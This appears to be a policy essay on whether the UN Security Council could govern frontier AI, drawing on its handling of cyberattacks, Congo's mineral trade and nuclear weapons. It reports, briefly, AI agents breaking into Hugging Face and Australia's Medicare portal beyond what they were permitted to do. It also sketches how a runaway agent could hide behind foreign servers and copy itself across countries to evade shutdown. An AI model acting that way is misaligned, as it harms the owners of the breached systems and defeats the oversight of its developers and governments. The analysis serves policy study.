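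The other disagreement was about the forum. Some members feared that a Council statement would interfere with negotiations in the General Assembly, which had taken up the subject in 1998 at Russia's initiative. Nebenzia, Russia's ambassador, had said in the debate that the discussion must include all UN members and not take place "within a tight circle of technologically developed states", according to The Moscow Times' *US, Russia at Odds as UN Council Confronts Threat of Cyberattacks* (2021). Estonia could not outvote the doubters on a presidential statement, so it dropped the draft.

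The Council adopted a presidential statement in October 2024 on how scientific developments affect peace and security. Switzerland drafted the statement, in which members promised to take scientific advances into account more systematically. During the negotiations, members removed a passage that encouraged the Secretary-General to cover such advances in his reports on particular countries. As of March 2026, the statement was still the Council's only stand-alone text on technology.

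Governments have been more willing to write letters to the Council about cyber incidents than to ask it for decisions. Albania told the Council in 2022 that it had cut diplomatic relations with Iran over an attack on Albanian government computer systems. Iran has repeatedly complained about Stuxnet, a program that attacked its nuclear facilities, and blames Israel and the United States. In 2025 Moldova accused Russia of cyberattacks during Moldova's parliamentary elections.

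Security Council Report finds that few of these letters invoke Article 39 and that the senders have generally not asked the Council to meet. None of the letters it describes calls an incident an armed attack, not even the one from Albania, which took about the strongest diplomatic step available. A government that alleged a threat to the peace would be under pressure to prove who was responsible and to say what it wanted the Council to do. If it instead describes a serious violation of sovereignty, it can put its complaint on record without doing either.

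### From a device to a person to a state

Attributing a cyberattack means establishing who was responsible for it. Investigators usually start with the victim's computers, whose logs may list the network addresses of the machines that connected to them. These machines are often only relays, because attackers route their traffic through rented servers and other people's hijacked computers. Attackers also sometimes plant clues that point to somebody else. To trace the attack to its source, investigators need records from each relay, and every country on the route has its own laws about handing them over.

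Locating the machine used in an attack does not identify the person using it. Investigators look for patterns that match earlier attacks, such as reused code, working hours or payments for servers, and intelligence agencies may add intercepted messages. In October 2020, seven months after the Council discussed the attack on Georgia, American prosecutors charged six officers of Unit 74455, partly over that attack.

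A hacker's nationality does not make his government responsible. The accusing state has to show that the government controlled, paid or supported him, or at least knew what he was doing and tolerated it. This is fairly easy when the hacker is an officer of a military intelligence service, but much harder when he belongs to a criminal gang whose links to the police are uncertain.

Even a government that is sure of the answer may publish only its conclusion, because showing its evidence could expose a secret source. Council members could see from the British figure of 95 per cent how confident the analysts were, but a sceptical delegation could not check their reasoning.

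Politics also influences how much proof delegations want. In June 2024 Nebenzia warned that until states solved the problem of attribution, Council discussions of cyber threats might become "another exchange of unsubstantiated allegations". When the Council met three months later over the explosions in Lebanon, nobody had claimed responsibility, but Nebenzia called them a terrorist attack and said that countries in the region had analysed the facts and drawn their own conclusions. The United States and the United Kingdom, which had been certain who was responsible in Georgia, avoided saying who was behind the explosions. In November, seven weeks after the meeting, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, acknowledged that he had approved the operation, according to DW's *Israel's PM acknowledges approval of Hezbollah pager attack* (2024).

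Both incidents had one main victim country and one principal suspect. An attack on many countries at once is harder to place on the Council's agenda. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware spread to about 150 countries and forced British hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments. The United States and the United Kingdom later blamed North Korea. Yet Security Council Report lists no Council meeting on technology between November 2016 and July 2019. With so many countries affected, no government was the obvious one to write to the Council, and no agenda item on a single country covered the harm.

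Members can discuss such an attack under the general item "Maintenance of international peace and security", which they used for both open debates on cyber threats. But a country item often comes with a UN mission, a sanctions committee or regular reports, which give the Council something to follow up. Cyber threats have no item of their own and no reporting cycle, so the next discussion depends on a member choosing to hold one.

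### Where AI is easier to find and where it is harder

A hacker can work from a rented room with a laptop, but a company that trains a frontier model needs thousands of specialized chips, large buildings for them and so much power that the local electricity company would almost certainly notice. It also has a registered office and named executives. If an agent runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can normally look up which account gave it a task and can cut the agent off. OpenAI traced the Medicare breach to its own agent by searching its records.

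This advantage disappears when someone else has a copy of the model. A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds to any input. They are stored in computer files, so a thief can copy them. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download and cannot recall them afterwards. Running a large model takes far less computing power than training it, and a few suitable servers in a commercial data centre attract no attention. Investigators might recognize the model from traces it left behind, but its developer might know nothing about the attack.

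| Danger | Where the source is | Where the harm is | Can the Council name a place? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ebola in 2014 | Three neighbouring countries | Almost entirely the same countries | Yes |
| Climate change | Emissions from almost every country | Worldwide, but worse in some regions | For one region at a time, such as Lake Chad |
| The hacking of Georgia | Russia, which denied it | Georgia | Yes for the victim, but members disputed the source |
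| AI on its developer's servers | A known company and its data centres | Any country with internet access | Yes, if the developer looks and reports |
| AI from copied or published weights | Any suitable server | Any country with internet access | Often only the victim's country |

An agent that acts through foreign servers can be hard to trace even when the original model is easy to locate. An agent with internet access could rent or break into machines in countries where neither its developer nor its user has any presence. The victim would see only the last machine, as with a human hacker. The agent could also move to new servers in minutes, while a government may wait weeks for records it requests from abroad.

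In a loss-of-control incident, investigators may never find anyone who ordered the attack, because no one did. They would look for whoever started the agent and ask what instructions it had, what safeguards were missing and whether anyone should have foreseen the result. These are questions about negligence, and investigators could not infer from the damage alone that a hostile government was responsible.

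AI is easier to locate than a cyberattack before anything has gone wrong, but often harder to locate afterwards. Ebola was the opposite, because nobody could have said in advance which village an outbreak would start in, but doctors knew where to go once people fell ill. Governments know where most AI development happens, which favours early measures such as protecting weights from theft and testing models before release. However, the United States and China would have to accept rules for their own industries.

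After an incident, the victim's location is the best starting point for bringing it to the Council. Suppose an agent running on copied weights shut down part of a country's electricity grid and hospital patients died. The government could, as Lebanon did, write to the Council within days, count the casualties and find a member to request a meeting under an existing agenda item. A country without an agenda item could ask for an emergency meeting, as Poland did. Neither government would need to know who was running the agent.

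Council members could also act on the location of the servers before anyone had identified the operator. UN members have agreed, in voluntary norms, not to knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber acts, and to respond when a state whose critical infrastructure is under attack asks for help. A government may not know that an agent is using a data centre on its soil, but it can no longer claim ignorance once the victim has told it. Since 2024 a global directory of contact points has helped governments reach each other about serious cyber incidents, and 121 states had named a contact by January 2026. At the meeting on Lebanon, Nebenzia said the directory was a Russian initiative and urged Lebanon to use it, although he generally wants cyber issues kept out of the Council.

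The Council could issue a statement asking governments to answer such requests quickly. Russia might support it because it would not accuse anyone. The statement would work best against an AI agent running on a few servers. If the agent had copied itself to servers in thirty countries, a delay by one government could leave it running.

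## Conflict minerals in Congo and the test of private control

Security Council Report points out that private companies own much of the infrastructure of cyberspace. A government that agreed to stop an AI agent on its territory would therefore usually have to order a company to switch off the servers. The Security Council can give orders to governments, but it has no courts or police of its own to enforce an order against a company. It faced this problem in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where businesses from several continents traded in minerals from areas that rebels and foreign armies controlled.

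The war that began in Congo in August 1998 had killed an estimated 3 million people by 2004, when the campaign group Rights and Accountability in Development (RAID) published *Unanswered questions*. Armed groups sold gold, diamonds and coltan, an ore used in electronics, to pay for weapons, and fought to control more mines. The Council appointed a panel of experts in 2000 to investigate the trade.

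### The experts' lists of 2002

Five experts and two part-time advisers produced the UN's *Final report of the Panel of Experts* (2002). They could not compel anyone to testify or hand over documents, so they relied on what people volunteered. They still learned a great deal. For example, someone gave them a memorandum in which Zimbabwe's defence minister proposed setting up a company in Mauritius to disguise the army's business interests in Congo.

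The panel recommended financial restrictions on 29 companies and 54 people it linked to the networks profiting from the war. It also named 85 companies, including some of the 29, as violating the voluntary Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. The panel listed 21 of the 85 companies in Belgium, 12 in the United Kingdom and nine in the United States. The 85 included Barclays, De Beers and Bayer. According to RAID, the panel never said which provisions of the guidelines it meant.

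Many of the 85 companies were several steps along the supply chain from the fighting. When the price of tantalum, the metal in coltan, rose sharply in 1999 and 2000, rebels and traders drove farmers off their land and forced some of them to mine. A factory overseas might have bought the metal without knowing this. The panel wanted such buyers to find out where their materials came from, and it called home governments that took no remedial measures "complicit".

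Companies protested to their governments and the Council that they had been given no chance to respond. In January 2003 the Council renewed the panel's mandate for six months and told it to verify its findings, publish the companies' reactions and clear names where necessary. RAID says the experts were "forced to backtrack". The UN Panel of Experts' *Letter dated 23 October 2003 from the Secretary-General* (2003) reports that 119 of the 157 listed parties had reacted. The panel declared 61 of those cases resolved and referred the rest of the 119 to governments or to the national offices that promote the OECD guidelines. The remaining 38 parties never replied.

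"Resolved" could mean that a company had admitted and corrected a fault, stopped trading with Congo, or persuaded the panel that its business was acceptable. The panel insisted that its original findings still stood. RAID complained that readers could not tell why the panel had closed many cases, which was unfair to responsible companies and benefited the others.

The publicity led banks to close accounts that the panel had brought to their attention, some diamond importers to drop Congolese suppliers, and Belgian prosecutors to indict several diamond dealers. Governments in the region were less responsive. The panel asked 12 of them what they had done to curb the trade, and only four answered. Zimbabwe answered that none of its nationals had ever been involved in illegal deals.

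### Two gold traders under sanctions

The Council never turned the panel's list of 29 companies into a sanctions list. It imposed an arms embargo on armed groups in eastern Congo in 2003 and later added travel bans and asset freezes. A committee of all fifteen Council members decides by consensus whom these measures cover, so any member can block a name.

On 29 March 2007 the committee listed Machanga and Uganda Commercial Impex (UCI), two gold exporters in Uganda. Machanga did regular business with Congolese traders closely linked to militias (UN Security Council, 2014). The committee treated this as assistance to armed groups, and so a breach of the arms embargo, although the company was buying gold and not supplying guns.

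The Council decides on an asset freeze, the committee names the company, governments give the decision force in their own law, and banks block the money. In 2010, three years after the listing, a bank in the United Kingdom froze Machanga's assets in an account belonging to another company, Emirates Gold. The Council still depends on governments and banks to carry out its freezes. The committee listed the Congo River Alliance, a rebel coalition, on 14 July 2026, and three days later the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Sanctions Notice* (2026) imposed the freeze under British regulations. If a government lacked such a law or did not enforce it, the listed group could still use money held in that country.

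The sanctions damaged the two companies more than the trade. UCI's bank accounts closed and it filed its last company return in 2013, but the United Nations noted in 2020 that its directors were still involved in buying gold from eastern Congo. Machanga's former owner and his brother were also still involved. The committee has not listed another trading company since March 2007. Its latest additions, announced in the United Nations' *Security Council 1533 Sanctions Committee Adds Six Individuals and Two Entities* (2026), are all armed groups or their leaders.

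### The due-diligence guidelines of 2010

In 2009 the Council asked its Congo experts, by then called the Group of Experts, to write guidelines for companies on due diligence, the checks a buyer makes on its suppliers. It supported the result in resolution 1952, adopted unanimously on 29 November 2010. The text, reproduced in the United Nations' *Renewing Arms Embargo on Democratic Republic of Congo* (2010), lists five steps a company should take: strengthen its management systems, identify the risks in its supply chain, respond to them, commission independent audits and publish what it finds.

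Members adopted the resolution under Chapter VII, but this part was not compulsory. They called on states to "urge" companies to follow the guidelines and to report on what they had done. The only threat was indirect, because the sanctions committee had to consider whether a company had exercised due diligence when deciding whether to list it for supporting armed groups through the mineral trade.

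Lezhnev (2010), in *U.N. Throws Weight Behind Effort to Curb Conflict Minerals*, written for the advocacy group Enough Project, predicted that companies ignoring the guidelines for a year would probably face UN sanctions, but none did. National law mattered more. In July 2010, the United States Congress had already passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which required companies reporting to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to disclose their use of minerals from Congo and its neighbours. The Council was not responsible for that law, but its experts tried to influence how the SEC applied it. According to ITSCI's *UN experts report publishes positive recommendations for supply chain due diligence* (2012), they wanted the SEC to include mitigation, an idea from the UN and OECD guidelines that lets a buyer reduce a risk without immediately abandoning the region.

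The SEC adopted its rule in August 2012, and a similar European Union law has applied to importers since 2021. These rules turned voluntary checks into a legal duty for many large companies. But the US government could also relax its enforcement. In 2017, after a court had struck down one of the required disclosures, SEC staff said they would not recommend enforcing the due-diligence part of the rule.

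Violence in Congo continued. In July 2026 the rebel movement AFC-M23 controlled a large part of the country and wrote to the sanctions committee complaining about the measures against its leaders, according to Africa Intelligence's *AFC-M23 challenges UN sanctions* (2026). It would be unfair to blame due diligence for the violence, since the war is also about land, ethnicity and relations with Rwanda. The rules had a narrower purpose, and even there gold was a weak point, because small, valuable loads are easy to smuggle. Xinhua's *UN Security Council renews DRC sanctions regime* (2026) reports that members unanimously extended the sanctions in June for another year.

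### The same tools against an AI company

Diplomats could borrow at least five tools from the Congo case: the naming of companies by experts, an asset freeze, an export ban, a due-diligence standard and a duty on the home state. In Congo the Council had already found a threat to peace, so it only had to show that a company was helping to sustain a war. A proposal to restrict an AI developer because of loss of control would need a new finding that the technology itself threatens peace, and the developer's government could veto the proposal.

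The Council would have to give experts a mandate to investigate AI companies before they could name any. It renewed the Congo panel in 2001 by presidential statement, which requires every member to agree, so the United States or China could easily stop a similar panel on AI. The NYU Center on International Cooperation suggests making more use of existing expert groups to monitor violations that involve technology. The Congo group, whose mandate runs to August 2027, could report which companies' AI tools armed groups were using. This would be useful against misuse in wars already on the Council's agenda, but it would not cover a break-in like the one at Hugging Face.

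The investigators would also find it harder to gather evidence without an AI company's cooperation than without a mineral trader's. In Congo, if a trader refused to talk, they could question miners, customs officers and people inside the militias. With an AI agent, the developer usually holds most of the evidence, as in the Medicare breach. Employees could leak it, at some risk to themselves. Several of the panel's sources in Congo had to leave the region after someone exposed them.

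Being named might still influence a frontier AI company more than it influenced a gold trader, because the company needs the trust of governments and large businesses. OpenAI's role in the 2026 incidents is already public, so naming it again would achieve little. Experts could add more by asking every leading developer the same questions, such as how soon it tells victims about an intrusion, and publishing the answers side by side. They should also let companies respond to allegations before publication, which would have spared the 2002 panel much of its later trouble.

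An asset freeze would require criteria for listing a company and the agreement of all fifteen members of a sanctions committee. A freeze on an American developer would work only if American banks applied it, since much of the money would be in the United States. It could also do more harm than the original fault, because the developer would matter to the public in a way that Machanga did not. A developer that could not pay its staff or electricity bills would have to cut off customers, perhaps including hospitals, and might be unable to protect its model weights from theft.

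The tool would suit a smaller company better. If a broker knowingly rented computing power to a militia under UN sanctions, and the militia used it to run a stolen AI model, the committee could argue, as it did about Machanga, that an ordinary commercial deal amounted to assisting an armed group. It would face the same problem of owners starting again under another name. That would be easy for a broker who rents servers, but much harder for a frontier developer, which would need to replace its chips and data centres.

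The 2002 panel rejected a ban on exporting Congo's raw materials. Many Congolese depended on the trade, and the panel thought the country would need massive aid to offset the humanitarian harm. A ban on exporting AI services would similarly hurt foreign customers, including those in poor countries with no developers of their own, while the company continued to train and test its models at home. The agents that broke into other systems in 2026 were mostly in testing or training, so a ban on sales would not have stopped them.

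Banning exports of advanced chips would be more practical, since customs officers can inspect shipments more easily than they can detect copied files. The Council could use such a ban to slow a developer in a country that has to import its chips. Most of the world's advanced chips are made in Taiwan, which is not a UN member and which China claims as its territory, so governments would dispute even who should enforce the ban. The United States and China would be unlikely to approve a ban aimed at their own developers.

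A due-diligence standard would be the easiest of these tools to adopt, and the five steps of 2010 apply quite well to AI. A developer would put someone in charge of safety, test its agents for dangerous behaviour, correct what it found, admit independent auditors and publish the results. The principle of mitigation would also be sensible, because it would let a company keep operating while it repaired a fault, unless the fault was too dangerous to allow that.

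It is much less clear what the auditors should check. In Congo an auditor could ask whether soldiers were taxing a particular mine, but AI auditors have no equally plain question to establish whether an agent is safe. They would also need access to models and records that developers regard as trade secrets. The Council could ask the UN panel on AI to describe good practice, though not to prescribe rules.

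Pressure from customers could make up for some of this weakness. Electronics companies asked their suppliers where metals came from, and a bank or ministry could refuse to buy AI services from a developer that hasn't had an independent audit. The threat of UN sanctions would add almost nothing, because it was not very credible against mineral traders after 2007 and would be less credible against a company whose home state can veto them.

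The remaining tool is a duty on home states to regulate frontier developers, such as by licensing them, inspecting them or making them report incidents. Resolution 1540 (2004) similarly requires every state to control private dealings in weapons of mass destruction. The duty would apply to all companies alike without implying wrongdoing by any of them, so American diplomats might prefer it to a resolution that named OpenAI. It would also give the work to national regulators, which can demand records and impose fines.

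The tool would fail if a government passed a weak law or did not enforce a good one. Other Council members could complain, but the United States or China would veto sanctions over its own failure. The Congo panel's unanswered letters suggest that requests for information achieve little when a government does not want to reply, and the panel was writing to governments far less powerful than these two.

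A willing government can put legal pressure on a company based in another country. Much of the legal pressure over Congo's minerals came from the United States and Europe, where manufacturers sold finished goods, and it reached traders and smelters elsewhere through their customers. The European Union already applies its AI Act to foreign developers that offer general-purpose models in its market. A Council recommendation could give more countries a common set of conditions for market access. These conditions would work better for products on sale than for internal models, such as the one that broke into Australia's Medicare portal, unless they also covered the developer's conduct during testing.

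### Who controls the source of the danger

Governments facing an epidemic, a warming climate or a cyberattack also depend on private companies, but not to the same extent.

| Danger | Who controls the source | Who has the main evidence | Whom governments can regulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ebola | Nobody | Clinics, laboratories and health ministries | Hospitals, airlines and travellers |
| Climate change | Millions of emitters, public and private | Scientists and public weather services | Emitters, especially energy producers |
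| Cyberattacks | States, gangs and individuals | Victims, security companies and intelligence agencies | Network owners, and hackers within reach of the police |
| Congo's minerals | Armed groups, armies and traders | Miners, traders, banks and officials | Traders, banks and manufacturers |
| Frontier AI | A few developers, until others obtain the weights | Mostly the same developers | Developers, chip suppliers and data centres |

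In Congo, the companies were usually accessories that paid for minerals while armed men did the killing. A frontier AI developer builds the system that may cause the harm, keeps the records that would explain it and employs many of the people best able to interpret them. Officials who suspect the developer of misjudging a risk may therefore need its help to prove it. The Congo panel needed patience and good sources, but it did not need mining companies' expertise to understand what was being traded.

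AI companies also have easier access to the Council. Mineral companies had to lobby it in 2002, whereas Sam Altman and other AI executives spoke in the chamber in September 2026. Members had good reason to invite them, since no one else could describe the newest systems as well. But a delegation with no experts of its own may have little to check the executives' statements against, and all the companies have an interest in which rules governments choose.

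An optimist could reply that a few companies in a few countries should be much easier to regulate than millions of emitters or unidentified hackers. Security Council Report describes many hacking tools as cheap and often open source, so the next attacker could be almost anyone. Frontier developers are easier to find, and they have lawyers who keep track of regulations. If the American and Chinese governments adopted the same reporting rule, they would cover most frontier development without first having to persuade 191 other countries.

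The reply is largely right about what those two governments could do, but they may hesitate to restrain their own companies because both see AI as a source of economic and military strength. A large developer can also influence its government far more than a small emitter can. And if developers keep publishing the weights of highly capable models, regulators will have to deal with everyone who downloads them, rather than a small number of companies.

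Having so few companies to deal with both helps and hinders the Council. The committee could put two Ugandan gold exporters on its sanctions list because no permanent member cared enough to protect them, but a permanent member would probably protect any leading American or Chinese developer.

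## The September 2026 meeting on frontier AI and the veto

On 23 September 2026, the Security Council heard briefings on frontier AI from Yoshua Bengio and the heads of three AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. France, which held the presidency that month, had called the meeting. The Center on International Cooperation describes it as the Council's first to focus on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. All four speakers asked governments to cooperate internationally. The American delegate warned against letting talk of cooperation turn into global governance. The United States can veto almost any Council decision that would act on the speakers' requests.

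### The meetings of 2023, 2024 and 2025

The United Kingdom convened the Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, the United States convened the second in December 2024, and South Korea convened the third in September 2025, according to Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). At the 2023 meeting, China said AI should not become a "runaway horse" and the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people, according to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*.

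In December 2024 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told the Council that there was "no evidence that current forms of AI present any existential risk", according to the United Nations transcript. He said that AI systems could not really reason or plan, and that the superintelligent systems he expected within a decade or two would remain under human control. Nineteen months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and kept going for five days. That makes his description of AI's limits look dated, though it doesn't refute his forecast about superintelligence.

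Antony Blinken, the American secretary of state, chaired the 2024 meeting and spoke in favour of "rules of the road" for AI. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Council that the United States would "totally reject" efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control of AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. American opposition is fairly recent, and a later president could drop it.

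Bengio also briefed the 2025 meeting, where he asked members to plan for loss of control even if its "probability is small" (transcript in United Nations, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, 2025). A year later he told them the dangers were real and imminent.

Before the 2025 debate, Security Council Report found that most members agreed about the opportunities and dangers of AI but not about the Council's role. Some wanted the Council to anticipate threats from new technology. Others preferred the General Assembly and specialist forums, and Russia was particularly worried that the Council would pre-empt negotiations already going on there.

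### What Bengio and the three executives asked for

Bengio named three threats: catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control. He wanted licences for frontier AI, a shared system for reporting incidents, and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). He also rejected the companies' explanation that competition prevents them from slowing down. Stanciuc reported him as saying that "the race is not a law of nature" and that the companies could slow down if they chose to.

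Altman said companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they can align it with human intentions, monitor it and keep it safe. He asked for common standards for measuring what frontier systems can do and how dangerous they are, fast and accurate incident reporting, and secure channels for governments and critical infrastructure operators to warn each other. He said the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone" (BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026)). OpenAI had taken twelve weeks to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, so it would have failed any reasonable version of the reporting standard he proposed.

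Amodei's proposals came closest to a plan for diplomats. He suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Governments would also need ways to assess frontier systems and verify that others were keeping their promises. Finally, he asked for common tests for misuse and loss of control, and a system for notifying governments of incidents that matter to global security.

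Delangue, whose company was hit in the July break-in, wanted to require developers to share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did. He worried less about powerful AI itself than about its unequal distribution between attackers and defenders, and between a few companies or countries and everyone else, so he asked for more open-source AI. He also warned against science-fiction imagery and describing AI in human terms, because he thought the resulting fear should not drive decisions.

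According to Chronicle.lu's *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful*, Delangue told the Council that Hugging Face had used a Chinese model to defend itself because comparable American tools had more restrictions. Safety rules that make a model refuse to discuss cyberattacks can hinder the people trying to stop one. Hugging Face has a commercial interest in open models, since developers use its platform to share them, but the example shows a real difficulty for anyone designing a licence. Bengio's licensing proposal is also hard to reconcile with the free release of highly capable models, because nobody can recall the copies if a regulator later withdraws the licence.

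All four speakers wanted developers to report or disclose incidents more fully, which was their clearest point of agreement. The Council could recommend such a change without finding that a threat to the peace exists.

### Where the permanent members stood

France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired the meeting. His government argued that AI fell within the Council's remit because it was making dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain. Barrot urged states to write rules together within the UN, strengthen oversight and create a global mechanism for governing AI, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a report for Xinhua's Chinese service (尚 and 谭, 2026).

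The British foreign secretary, Miliband, said governments had to ensure that AI was safe and AI companies were transparent, and prepare better for accidents. He thought people would get the full benefits of AI only if it was regulated. This continued Britain's earlier position. In 2025 David Lammy, then deputy prime minister, had told the Council that superintelligence was "on the horizon" (Lammy, in *We must ensure AI strengthens peace and security*).

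Russia's deputy ambassador also wanted humans to keep control of AI but said each state should decide on its own controls. The ambassador added that any international dialogue had to be inclusive, based on consensus and between governments. Limiting the dialogue to governments would not suit a system in which companies help to write the standards.

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against "digital hegemony", called AI "a shared asset for all humanity" and wanted technology companies to submit to public oversight, according to The News International. He had made similar points in December 2024, when he told the Council that AI was not a cake for a small group of people and objected to discriminatory barriers (Zhang, *China's envoy*, 2024). Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu also said at the 2025 meeting that consensus on global governance was urgently needed (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs,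 *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting*, 2025).

Kratsios, again speaking for the United States, said rapid progress at the frontier was no reason to pause, and that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as the Center on International Cooperation quotes him. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) contrasts this position with that of China, which did not oppose oversight within the UN.

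The contrast between China and the United States may be smaller than it looks. China could support UN oversight at little risk as long as it expected the United States to refuse. As far as is known, Fu did not offer to let foreign inspectors into Chinese laboratories. A government's support for oversight is hard to judge until it makes such an offer.

The American position also has a reasonable defence. Slowing developers delays useful discoveries as well as dangerous ones, and Amodei himself told the Council that Anthropic had found what might be a new mechanism for gene editing. If American companies obeyed a rule and Chinese companies evaded it, the most advanced AI would be developed in China, where the press and courts are less free to examine it. International inspectors might also leak trade secrets to competitors. Verification of the kind Amodei proposed would reduce evasion if it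 worked, but it would increase the risk of leaks because inspectors would have to see more.

Among the elected members, Liberia's ambassador said any technology that affects warfare, sovereignty and geopolitical stability was "squarely within the purview of the Council", though he warned against both too much and too little regulation of AI.

The Council does not appear to have adopted any text on frontier AI at the meeting or since. The subject came up again on 24 November at an open debate on technology and conflict, where Secretary-General António Guterres said the Council had a "special duty" to keep competition over new technologies from destabilizing peace. He added that the countries with the greatest AI capabilities had the greatest responsibility, according to Xinhua. On 18 November, a new informal expert group of Council members on technology, peace and security had met for the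 first time, UN News reported. Such a group can keep members talking between formal meetings, but it cannot make decisions for the Council.

### The host of the developers has a veto

Stanford University's AI Index counted 40 notable AI models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from Chinese institutions and three from European. "Notable" is a looser category than "frontier", so these figures probably understate how concentrated the most advanced work is. In May 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the large AI clusters it had recorded, and China about 15 per cent. These shares are rough, because the list covered only a tenth to a fifth of the world's total and both countries have built many data centres since then.

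The two states whose cooperation the Council would need most can therefore each block it. If members wanted inspectors to examine an American model that had broken into hospitals, the United States could veto the resolution. Even if it abstained, the inspectors would need American visas, court orders and help from officials to get into the data centre. The same would be true of a Chinese model and the Chinese government. The United Kingdom has some influence because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but DeepMind's parent company is American.

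For this reason, abolishing the veto would help less than its critics hope, because the Council probably could not enforce the order that the veto now blocks. Fourteen members could outvote the United States, but they could not make it open the building. They could impose sanctions, but that would make little sense when most of the advanced AI used in their own hospitals and ministries is developed there.

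This argument applies to coercion but is weaker against milder measures. A recommendation needs no enforcement and can still influence companies, insurers and other governments, so vetoing one does prevent something useful. A resolution asking all states to set deadlines for incident reporting might lead dozens of governments to pass laws, but one permanent member could block it even if the other fourteen Council members voted for it.

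The veto also affects draft resolutions that never reach a vote. Diplomats usually find out in private what a permanent member will accept and remove the rest, so the record of vetoes understates the veto's influence. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Does the UN Security Council Do?* notes that critics blame the veto for the Council's paralysis over wars in Gaza, Iran and Ukraine. A sponsor of an AI resolution would have those examples in mind before starting to draft.

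A developer in a small country might have no more protection than the Ugandan gold traders had. The veto would thus make it harder for the Council to act against the companies with the most advanced systems than against newcomers.

### The Australian breach in a vote

Australia could have had the Medicare breach discussed even if the United States objected, because holding a meeting is a procedural matter and cannot be vetoed. Any further step would have depended on the kind of vote it required.

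| Step | What it needs | Could the United States block it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Circulating a letter | A request from Australia | No |
| Holding a meeting and inviting OpenAI | Nine votes if anyone objects | No |
| Presidential statement | Agreement of all fifteen members | Yes, as could any other member |
| Investigation under Article 34 | Nine votes and no veto | Yes, unless it had to abstain |
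| Recommendation under Chapter VI | Nine votes and no veto | Yes, unless it had to abstain |
| Binding rule under Chapter VII | Nine votes, no veto and a finding under Article 39 | Yes |

Australia could have submitted a draft resolution without a Council seat, but a Council member would have had to request a vote on it.

The powers that drafted the voting rules in 1945 did not treat an investigation as procedural, even though it might seem only to gather facts. They argued that it could start a chain of events ending in enforcement, so permanent members should be able to veto the investigation itself. American diplomats could make the same argument about an inquiry into OpenAI.

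The 1959 precedent on Laos offers a possible way round this. The Council's president ruled that creating a subcommittee was a procedural matter, and the Council created it despite the Soviet Union's vote against it. Australia's supporters could have proposed a similar body to receive statements and documents from governments and companies. The United States supported the 1959 ruling, so an American objection would have been embarrassing, though probably not impossible. The subcommittee could not have forced OpenAI to give it anything, but Altman had just asked for better incident reporting in front of the Council and would have found it awkward to refuse.

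The United States would have had to abstain under Article 27(3) only if Australia had turned its complaint into a dispute with the American government and kept the draft within Chapter VI. American lawyers could have answered that Australia's complaint was against a company, which had apologized.

Past practice would have favoured the Americans. In 1960 Argentina complained to the Council that Israeli agents had abducted the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann from its territory. Argentina, then a Council member, did not vote because it was a party to the dispute. In 1986, however, the United States plainly voted in its own case when it vetoed a resolution calling on it to comply with an International Court of Justice judgment that Nicaragua had won against it. No court can quickly overrule a permanent member that votes when it should abstain, so the abstention rule depends on the member's own restraint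 or on a Council president willing to disregard its vote.

Even a victory on this point would have given Australia only a recommendation, not a binding rule.

Discussion would have continued after a veto, because since 2022 the General Assembly has had to meet within ten working days of any veto to debate it. American diplomats would then have had to explain to all UN members why governments should not be told promptly that an AI agent had entered their systems, when OpenAI's own chief executive supports telling them. A mild draft might have put more pressure on Washington than a tough one, because vetoing it would have been harder to defend. Nine Council members can also call an emergency session of the Assembly without the agreement of the permanent five, as members did in February 2022 after Russia vetoed a resolution on its invasion of Ukraine. But that procedure is meant for cases where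 there appears to be a threat to the peace or a breach of it, and a break-in at a statistics website would have been very unlikely to qualify.

### Nuclear weapons and the five exempt states

The permanent members have been in this position before, judging other countries' use of a dangerous technology while owning it themselves. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed putting atomic energy under an international authority with its own inspectors. Bernard Baruch, who presented the plan, insisted that no veto should protect a country that broke the rules. The Soviet Union wanted the American bombs destroyed first and would not give up its veto. The plan failed, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

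Governments eventually agreed on a rule with exceptions. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 allows nuclear weapons only to states that had exploded a device before 1967, the same five that now hold permanent seats. All other states that joined promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections. The five promised only to negotiate in good faith about disarmament, and they let the IAEA inspect civilian facilities they choose.

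The Council helped apply this unequal rule. It condemned the Indian and Pakistani tests of 1998, and it imposed sanctions on North Korea and Iran in 2006. It has never imposed sanctions on a permanent member over that member's own arsenal. On this evidence, the Council would probably restrict an AI programme in a country without a veto and leave the American and Chinese programmes alone.

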